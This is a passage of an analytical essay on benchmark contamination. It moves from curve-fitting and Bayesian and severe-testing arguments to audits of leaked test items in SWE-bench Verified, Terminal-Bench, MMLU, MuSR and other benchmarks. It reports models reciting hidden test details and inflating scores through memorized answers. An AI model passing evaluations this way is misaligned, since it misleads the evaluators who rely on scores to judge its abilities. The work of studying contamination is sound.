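Suppose a shop sells 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4 kettles in its first five weeks. The best-fitting straight line misses all five points, by up to 1.2 kettles, and predicts sales of 5.4 in week six. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, but it predicts sales of minus 24 in week six because it follows the random ups and downs as well as the trend. Fitelson and Sharber explain in *Some Remarks on the Model Selection Problem* that a perfect curve like this exists for any set of points, and that it tends to do very poorly on new ones.

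One safeguard is to penalize complexity. The Akaike information criterion scores a type of curve as follows:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve of that type}) - k$$

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers. If kettle sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the perfect curve scores 1.8 higher than the line on the first term. But the curve has five adjustable numbers and the line has two, so the curve scores 3 lower on the second. Overall, the line scores 1.2 higher and should predict better.

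Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it lacks a safeguard like this. They imagine Annie, who has all the data before she proposes a theory, and Penny, who proposes hers from some of the data and correctly predicts the rest. If we can see both theories and compare their Akaike scores, it makes no difference which data each of them had. But if the theories or the methods behind them are hidden, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more than Annie's, because an overfitted theory would probably have predicted badly.

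Cross-validation is another safeguard, and it gets predictions out of data already in hand. The analyst leaves out one data point, fits the formula to the others, checks how far off its prediction is for the omitted point, and repeats this for every point. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, work through an example with six measurements. A formula with two inputs fits all six better than a formula with one, but its predictions for the omitted points are off by 19.0 on average, compared with 13.8 for the simpler formula. Every measurement helps both to fit the formulas and to judge them, so using data twice isn't always a mistake.

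### Is a trained model like a fitted curve?

A language model is a kind of fitted curve, with billions of adjustable numbers instead of five, and fresh questions are a way to check the curve away from its training text. Hitchcock and Sober's argument fits this case better than it fits much of science. Physicists often want to know whether a theory is true, which is a bigger claim than that it predicts well. Saying that a model has a capability is only a prediction that it will succeed on new problems of a certain kind. Outsiders who test a commercial model are also like someone who can't inspect Annie's theory or her method.

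A version of Musgrave's objection applies here too. If two developers ended up with identical networks, and only one had trained on the test, both networks would have the same capabilities. A pass by the unexposed network would be good evidence about both. Training history therefore matters only as a clue to what the network can do, though a valuable one, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's capabilities by inspecting its billions of parameters.

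The comparison is weaker for complexity. Counting adjustable numbers works for kettles, but large networks can match noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this "benign" overfitting is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalize better. A perfect match to the training data therefore doesn't prove that a network has only memorized it. The network that learned clock arithmetic, for example, both memorized its sums and developed a general method.

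Memorized test answers also differ from the kettle curve in that most of them are correct, so a model that recalls them hasn't been fitting random noise. But both the model and the curve can be right at the known points and still be wrong by any amount elsewhere, so both need to be checked on new points.

### Training history in Bayes' rule

A Bayesian can accept most of this without a special rule about how theories are built. Steele and Werndl show why with two rival formulas that each have three adjustable numbers. Either formula can fit the first three measurements exactly, so those measurements have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds between the two unchanged. For the fourth measurement, one formula gives 10 and the other about 11.1. The result is 10, which rules out the second formula. In other cases the data used for fitting do favour one formula, and a Bayesian then counts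 them as evidence for it.

A language model's training history affects how likely it is to pass without the capability. The table applies the earlier invented figures, a prior of 0.2 and a 90% pass rate for capable systems, to three models that pass the same test.

| Training history | Chance of a pass without the capability | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that the item was in the data | 0.14 | 6.4 | 0.62 |
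| 80% chance that the item was in the data | 0.74 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Item certainly absent, but so much training on the format that shortcuts work half the time | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.31 |

The model in the last row was never trained on the item, yet its pass is still weak evidence of ability. A search for leaked questions would not have flagged that model, which is a good reason for Schmon to speak of optimisation histories.

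Heavy training can also raise the prior, because training a model on thousands of river-crossing puzzles may well teach it to solve them. If the prior rose to 0.5, the last model's posterior would be 0.64, the highest of the three. The pass would still have added only 0.14, and most of the confidence would come from knowing how the developer trained the model.

### Where Mayo would disagree

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, reaches similar verdicts on many cases by different reasoning. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), she says that a hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

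Hitchcock and Sober applied this definition to the example of Marsha, who measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is 150 cm long, give or take a centimetre. She built her conclusion from the data, so it would have fitted her reading whatever the length of the desk. They objected that, on one interpretation of severity, her conclusion had passed no test at all. Mayo answers that a procedure should be faulted only for its chance of producing a false conclusion, which can be very low even when the procedure is certain to produce some conclusion.

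The same distinction is useful for trained models. A pass is open to serious objection if the training would have produced it whether or not the model had learned to solve such problems, but not merely because the developer kept training until the model passed.

Mayo contrasts Marsha with a researcher who compares breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 traits and reports only the most striking difference. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. A developer who tries 20 benchmarks and announces only the best result has the same problem.

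Bayesians can agree with all of this, but Mayo would reject their use of priors. Someone who is already 95% sure that a model can solve river-crossing puzzles will be just as sure after it passes one that was certainly in its training data, and a Bayesian may reasonably keep that belief. Mayo would say that the pass has not tested the claim, whatever other grounds there are for it. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) says that finding well-tested claims is a different goal from finding probable ones.

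Mayo would probably also refuse to average over the possibilities that the test did and did not leak. On the earlier figures, a Bayesian who thinks a leak is as likely as not gives an incapable system a 50% chance of passing. But Mayo uses probabilities to describe how often a procedure goes wrong, and whether a file was in the training data is a fixed fact, so the test was either fairly severe or hardly severe at all. She puts the burden on the tester to show which, much like the sceptics who want proof that a test was clean before they count a pass.

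Mayo and a Bayesian would disagree even about fresh questions if the tester kept adding more until the score looked better than guessing. A Bayesian who has all the system's answers would ignore why the tester stopped, but Mayo would take it into account because stopping this way makes a system that is only guessing more likely to seem able.

### Three questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between the three views is about facts concerning models and tests, such as how often test questions, or close copies of them, get into training data. Sceptics assume that anything public has probably leaked, defenders don't think a possible leak is enough to dismiss a pass, and people who look at training histories expect leakage to vary between models and benchmarks.

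The views also differ on how much exposure helps, which determines how much a pass is still worth after a confirmed leak.

The remaining question is whether models that do well on old tests also do well on questions they can't have seen. If they nearly always do, the defenders are right that a learned pattern can apply broadly enough to count as a capability. If their scores usually fall sharply, the sceptics were right to discount the original scores. If scores hold up for some models but fall sharply for others with the same original score, evaluators will have to consider how the developer trained each model when they interpret its score.

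## Exact copies: how often they occur and how much they raise scores

In audits of 2026 models, the share of a test's questions that appeared word for word in the training data ranged from none to nearly all. When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders have to judge from what the model can recite. Even developers sometimes discover a leak from a model's behaviour, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

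### SWE-bench Verified

This benchmark has 500 programming tasks. Each comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's developers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes every one of a set of tests the model doesn't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is solved, and others check that nothing else has broken. Because the projects are public, the reports, fixes and tests were online before the benchmark existed.

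OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for a task about type hints in diagrams, from a tool called Pylint, import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

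The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and the audit did not cover the other 362. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework the task came from.

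To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 knew the description, the official fix and the tests, and it had 15 turns to coax out details that it had not supplied. Another model graded how much each reply gave away. All three models could recite something:

- GPT-5.2, given a snippet of one description, produced the official fix with the right class and method names. The fix also covers a missing password, which the description does not mention.
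- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word.

These examples differ in strength. The official Astropy fix deleted the lines that Opus quoted, so they were already in the public code, and reciting them doesn't prove that the model had seen the fix. Gemini's line numbers are stronger evidence, since nobody could work them out from an identifier. OpenAI published examples but no count of how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, so the audit proves that leaks happened but doesn't show how common they were.

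The 31 unlikely passes are themselves evidence of exposure. If a description doesn't determine what the tests will accept, a model needs luck or prior knowledge as well as skill to pass. Suppose a model that has never seen the fix uses the required name 5% of the time, and one that has seen it uses the name 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of exposure by 12, which raises a 50% probability of exposure to about 92%.

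If the tasks tend to leak together, better performance on the faulty ones also makes a model's passes on the sound ones weaker evidence of ability. With the pass rates used earlier (0.9 for a capable system, 0.9 for an exposed one without the capability, 0.1 for an unexposed one without it), raising the chance of exposure from 50% to 92% cuts the likelihood ratio of a pass from 1.8 to about 1.1.

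A single pass of this sort could be a lucky guess, because a good programmer picks up a project's naming habits, but thirty-one are hard to explain that way. GPT-5.2 may well have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark, but either way it had information about the answer that the task was supposed to withhold.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model produced a complete official fix.

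### The November 2026 audit

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) used two probes to look for leaks in newer models. One probe is for base models, which have only been pretrained, and the other is for post-trained models.

Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples and a new question, then stop it once it has answered. Qin and colleagues instead let the model keep writing, and tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks this way. A base model will continue with more questions in the same format, so they checked whether those questions were other items from the same test. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options or accompanying text, and the official answer exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. The table shows six of the benchmarks, including OpenBookQA (elementary science), GPQA (graduate-level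 science) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

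Coincidence can't explain how ERNIE wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order and reproduced the typo "examble". Matches are weaker evidence of memorization on WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ by one word. All four models matched 13% to 14% of it, probably because a model that has just read one sentence of a pair can write the other without having seen it in training.

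Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is deliberately harsh, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of those items anyway.

Their figures also allow a fairer comparison, between the items ERNIE recited and those it didn't. On GPQA, it got 76% of the recited items right and 50% of the rest. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so the recited items seem to account for all of ERNIE's lead. On GSM8K, it got 92% of the recited items right and 87% of the rest, and on OpenBookQA, 99% and 97%. The leak apparently raised ERNIE's score a lot on the hard test but hardly at all on the easy ones. The comparison is rough, because the unrecited items may also have leaked and may differ in difficulty.

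For post-trained models, the audit used Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks have hidden tests. One task is to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but the tests require specific ones. When the examiners asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges exactly as they appear in the tests. When asked this way, it gave at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 9 of 63 when it was simply solving the task. The counts for its predecessor, Kimi K3, were 6 and 1.

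An automatic judge did the counting, and a stronger model may just be better at guessing sensible rules. But in the study that this probe copied, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker had reported earlier that month that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule even after they edited a task to contradict it. Guessing is a poor explanation for that result.

The audit also repeated a test with altered tasks. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, takes 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE, changes the requirements or starting code, and updates the tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames.

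| Model | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |

Both models kept about four-fifths of their success rate on the altered tasks, which they could not have done by repeating solutions to the original tasks. The drops of 13 and 16 points could have come from leaked tasks, heavy training on similar tasks, or alterations that made some tasks harder. Testing a model known not to have seen the original tasks would have helped distinguish these causes, but the audit did not include one.

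### What a clean result from a leak detector is worth

Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not prove the training data were clean. A clean result is less reassuring the more leaks the detector misses, and researchers can measure how many it misses only on models whose training data they control.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models from scratch on data in which each test item appeared a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256. They tried several standard detectors, which rely on text being more predictable to a model that has trained on it. They scored each detector by how often it ranked an item that was in the training data above one that wasn't, so guessing scores 50%. On MMLU questions, the best detector scored 58% for items that had appeared once, 73% for four times, 94% for 16 and 100% for 64.

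*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* uses another kind of detector, which compares original and paraphrased items. In a trial on models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test items, it flagged between 62% and 75%, depending on how intensive the training was. It flagged none of the eight models trained on reworded items. It raised no false alarms, but only two clean models were available to check this.

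Suppose there is a 50% chance that a test leaked, and a detector catches 75% of leaks with no false alarms. A clean result lowers the chance of a leak to 20%. With the usual invented pass rates, this raises the likelihood ratio of a pass from 1.8 to 3.5, still far below the 9 for a test that certainly never leaked. For items that appeared only once in the training data, a detector might flag 10% of copied items and 5% of uncopied ones. A clean result would lower the chance of a leak only from 50% to 49%.

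The leaks these detectors miss are mostly ones the model has learned little from, which are the least likely to raise its score. Reworded copies are an exception, because filters and detectors can miss them even when the model has learned a lot from them.

Developers can detect leaks better than outsiders because they control the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers plant a few test items in that data and record how often each appears. The planted items show how a detector responds when an item has leaked, and in simulations ten of them were enough to calibrate a simple detector.

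The same simulations showed that removing leaked items can still leave a score too high. Removal works if the leaked items are a random sample, but if the hard items leaked, the remaining test is too easy. The remedy is to estimate how the model would have done on the leaked items, for instance from another model's results on them, but this takes much more data than calibrating a detector.

### How many copies it takes

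In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data of small models. They first trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb named after the Chinchilla model. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52% of the questions left out of its training data, 68% of those planted four times, 82% of those planted 12 times and 95% of those planted 144 times.

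This evidence suggests that a handful of copies is a serious problem for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Most modern models train on far more, and Bordt and colleagues found that the extra text can remove the effect. They planted the questions early in the training of a model with 124 million parameters, then continued training on new text. After a further 100 tokens per parameter (five times the Chinchilla amount), the model did no better on the planted questions than on unseen ones, even those it had seen 144 times. The forgetting stalled when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

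They also trained OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on four copies of each question, which raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. Normal training then resumed, and 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining run.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step in which the training program slightly shrinks every parameter after each update. The fraction of an update made at step $t_1$ that directly survives to step $t_2$ is:

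$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of the existing weights, and 100,000 steps keep about 5%. Models in the experiments forgot faster than this formula implies, so Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate forgetting in runs too expensive to repeat. They concluded that Meta's Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, but this conclusion does not cover the other 90%.

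*The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 paper, tries to explain why leaks have large effects in some experiments and negligible effects in others. It proposes that memorization depends on a model's number of parameters (its capacity) and on how much memorizing the test would improve its predictions over the whole training text (its incentive). The paper treats the test's share of that text as a dose. One copy of 10,000 questions made up about 0.003% of the text for one of Bordt and colleagues' models. In 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Llama 3 trained on, the same copy's share would be about a thousand times smaller.

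Results from the Hubble models, which have up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to 500 billion tokens, fit this account. Wei and colleagues found that a single copy could raise accuracy on three benchmarks when the model was trained on 100 billion tokens. The effect grew more slowly with 500 billion tokens, and larger models needed fewer copies to show it. Smaller models that were trained on the test items only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end, while those trained on them in the last quarter memorized more than usual.

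Training on exact copies of test items barely changed the Hubble models' accuracy on unseen items from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, the models did worse on the twin of a memorized sentence, which has similar wording but a different answer, than on sentences they had not seen. They seem to have repeated the memorized answer.

### When the model has to write the answer

A model can pick one of four options with only a faint memory of the test. Writing out a solution takes a much stronger memory, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* with the 5,000 competition problems of the MATH test. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. Scores stayed close to those of models that had not seen the test up to about 10 copies, then jumped to the maximum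 at around 100.

When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, so the models had learned no mathematics. According to the trend that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted, even one copy of the test in the training data made the official solutions more predictable to almost every model than unlimited training on clean data would have. A leak can therefore leave a clear statistical trace in a model without raising its score.

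A model reciting a memorized solution can lose the rest of it after one wrong token. If it gets each token right 99% of the time, it has only a 2% chance of getting through 400 tokens without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 67%. This fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found when they made the models choose their words more randomly. Scores roughly halved for lightly contaminated models but fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones, and the drop was largest for long solutions. A model that works problems out can recover from an odd choice of words, so recitation in these small models is probably more brittle than whatever mixture of memory and reasoning a leading model uses.

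*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolated recall in larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in. The right value depended only on a private fact that nobody could deduce from the task. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two add-on modules, one on the facts for half the tasks and one on the facts for the other half, repeating each record 32 times. Singh could therefore compare, for every task, a version of the model trained on its fact with a version that was not.

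Unexposed models scored 25%, the score expected from guessing. Exposed models scored between 28% and 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points. If a model always answers correctly when it recalls the fact and guesses otherwise, these models recalled it in only 4% to 14% of attempts. Most of the gain remained after rewording. The size of the effect is little guide to ordinary leaks, though, because Singh ran the modules well below full strength. The experiment is better evidence that a model can train on a fact dozens of times and still usually fail to use it.

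The effect on scores also depends on what the model remembers. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* reports that three models with about 7 billion parameters could recite the answer options for 6.5% to 7% of MMLU questions, and that their accuracy on those questions was 47.2% lower than on the others. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, since a harder version of MMLU had dropped most of the memorized questions as too easy. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, counted an item as recited only if the model also produced the correct answer, and on GPQA, ERNIE did far better on the recited items than on the others.

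### From small models to the largest

The leading commercial models are much bigger than any of these and train on much more text. Size makes memorizing easier and extra text makes it harder, so the net effect depends on how much text a model trains on relative to its size. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are more than ten times the Chinchilla amount for the 70-billion-parameter version, but less than twice the Chinchilla amount for the 405-billion-parameter version. The forgetting that Bordt and colleagues saw is therefore more plausible for mid-sized models with long training than for the very largest.

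The other big difference is post-training. It comes last, leaving little further training in which the model could forget, so test items there should inflate scores more than the same number of copies early in pretraining. Post-training can also make a model forget test items it memorized earlier. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their heavily contaminated models on MATH's official practice problems, the models became worse at predicting the test solutions they had memorized.

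Estimates from real models vary widely. Bordt and colleagues cite Meta's calculation that overlap may have raised Llama 3's scores by as much as 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense, and OpenAI's conclusion that it made very little difference for GPT-4. *Contamination Inflates Scores* compared results on original and paraphrased questions for 47 public models from that generation or earlier. After it allowed for differences in difficulty, models usually scored less than 4 points higher on the original wording. The largest gap was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

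The probability that an item was in the training data, e, varies too much across models and tests for a single estimate. The four base models in the November audit recited shares of HumanEval ranging from 7% to 96%, and models recite only part of what they have seen. Without information about the particular model, any value from 0.3 to 0.95 is defensible for an item from a famous benchmark that has been online for years. For a newer or less copied public test, 0.05 to 0.5 seems more reasonable.

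The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model give a rough idea of r, the chance that an exposed system without the capability passes. Assuming that copies never turned right answers into wrong ones, four copies corrected about 32% of the answers the model would otherwise have got wrong, twelve corrected 63% and 144 corrected 90%. The table applies those shares to a system without the capability that would pass 10% of the time if unexposed. It also assumes an even chance of exposure, a 90% pass rate for capable systems and a prior of 0.2.

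| Copies in training | r | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen but completely forgotten | 0.10 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 3.7 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| 144 | 0.91 | 1.8 | 0.31 |

The top of the table is more likely to apply if a few copies appeared early in a long pretraining run, and the bottom if there were many copies or they appeared in post-training, particularly if the answer is short. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows which case applies, so r could be almost anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

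## Reworded copies and practice on the same kind of problem

Training data with no exact copy of a test can still prepare a model for it if the data includes reworded versions of the questions or other questions of the same type.

### Searching by meaning

A search for matching words misses most reworded copies, so Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data by meaning. They used a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for passages with similar content. They searched all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test question, they took up to 100 texts per dataset from the closest 0.1% and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each was a semantic duplicate. They then rechecked the duplicates it found with a stronger Gemini model.

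They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a test set of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. They regard these shares as lower bounds, because they sampled only a small part of the pretraining data and Gemini 3 Flash missed some real duplicates. But false alarms could inflate the shares, since one mistake in hundreds of comparisons is enough to count a problem as duplicated. This is a minor concern for MBPP, where 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates. For CodeForces, the search confirmed only 1,150 pairs, or about 2.5 per problem, so even a few false alarms per thousand comparisons would inflate the 76% noticeably.

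The definition of a duplicate was also broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two texts were different problems that the same algorithm solves. One MBPP task asks for the biggest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The same method works for both if the programmer thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, and noticing that takes some skill. The 76% and 100% therefore come closer to measuring how well the training data covers the methods a test needs than how often its questions leaked.

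Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicates they had found. The table shows the share that each one removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 50-character strings (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Matching 13-word runs (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the methods they tried, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

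Olmo 3's developers had already filtered this data, which probably removed the easiest duplicates to catch, so these filters might do better on raw text. Even so, readers can learn almost nothing about reworded copies from a developer's statement that it decontaminated its data.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data, an error the developers have since fixed. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. If the whole rise came from the leaked puzzles, accuracy on them went up by only about 9 points. The score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous training phase, and the search found no copies in that phase's data.

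### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on the original items from both halves. The model would improve only on the half it had seen if it had learned particular answers, but on both if it had learned something general about the benchmark. As a control, they also tested it on a different benchmark meant to need a similar ability, to see whether the improvement extended beyond the original benchmark.

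One of the three was a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning problems. A program generated each two-suspect story from a logic tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. A new story from the same tree is a semantic duplicate because it requires the same deduction from different text.

| Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
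| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: new stories from the same trees | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: different solutions to the same tasks | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

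On MuSR, Olmo 3's score rose by about 20 points on both halves, so it had learned how to solve mysteries of this type, not just memorized who the murderers were. The quality of the worked solutions also mattered. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them, Olmo 3 reached about 82% instead of 86% or 87%.

The other benchmarks gave different results. Exact copies of MBPP tasks raised scores mainly on the seen half, much as in the earlier experiments with planted copies. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and a version with new categories, shuffled clues and new wording lowered the score by almost 9 points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, including many of the supposedly unseen ones.

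Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern shallow generalization, because the gains reached unseen items but mostly not the control tests. They admit that the controls were weak. The control for MuSR was True Detective, a set of detective puzzles so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28% where guessing would score about 24%, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, which has science questions rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval was a much better match for MBPP, and its score rose by nearly 12 points after training on new solutions to MBPP tasks, though the programming scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The improvement on unseen MuSR items is well established, but it is not well established that gains are limited to the benchmark trained on, and for short programs they apparently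 were not.

They also trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its data that were closest to the test items without being duplicates. Scores didn't rise, and they conclude that a similar topic isn't enough to raise them. This comparison is weak for MuSR, because the closest texts in the data weren't murder mysteries or anything like them. Besides, for the unseen half, the stories that Olmo 3 trained on were practice on the same kind of problem, since they didn't duplicate anything in it.

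### A more realistic dose

Developers don't normally fine-tune a model on half a benchmark and nothing else. To estimate a natural dose, Spiesberger and colleagues went back to MBPP, where 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates. That makes about 4 duplicates of any given test item per 10,000 training examples. They took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories. After ten passes through this data, three models did better on the unseen stories than the same models trained on clean data:

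| Model | Clean data | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

With two suspects, guessing scores 50%, so a model would score 62.4% if it solved a quarter of the mysteries and guessed the rest. For Olmo 3, the result also depends on when training stopped. There was no difference after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the model trained on clean data got worse.

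That amount of duplication is realistic for a benchmark like MBPP, whose simple tasks are common on the web, but the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. A gain of 10 or 11 points is therefore a reasonable guess for benchmarks like MBPP, but too high for one with unusual problems.

### What an unseen item can no longer show

Testing a model on items held out of its training data is the standard safeguard against memorization, and it still works for that purpose. But on MuSR, it doesn't distinguish a model that reasons well in general from one that has practised on the same kind of problem.

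Claude Opus 4.5 solves 91.6% of these mysteries, and Olmo 3 solved 66% before the fine-tuning. At those rates, Opus is about 700 times as likely as Olmo 3 to solve twenty in a row, so a perfect run would help an examiner tell which of the two had produced it. After Olmo 3 had trained on exact copies of the other half of the benchmark, it solved 87.3% of the unseen mysteries, and Opus would be only 2.6 times as likely to produce the same run. Yet the control test gave no evidence that Olmo 3 had become better at solving mysteries in general.

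A developer that keeps part of its benchmark secret therefore gets less protection than it seems. If the published part has been online long enough, models will have trained on problems similar to the secret ones.

### Giving old and new models the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this kind of practice in 56 models, none newer than 2024. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's format or subject in training, and they don't consider it cheating. It includes adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing the mix of training text by how well trial models score on benchmarks.

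They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such methods. Newer models usually train with more computing power, so they fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. The constant c_e marks the point where scores begin to rise above guessing, and α sets how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

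Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave the practice to only some of the older models, those models led the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. That lead disappeared once all the models had practised.

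Leaked questions could in principle have produced the original gap, but results from a different test format are evidence against that on MMLU. In the usual format, the model sees four lettered options and picks a letter. In the cloze format, the examiner shows the model only the question and checks which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models had no significant lead on MMLU with cloze scoring, so their advantage seemed to come from being better at multiple choice rather than from greater knowledge. They also had no lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring, but they led by 11 or 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

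### Preparation or distortion

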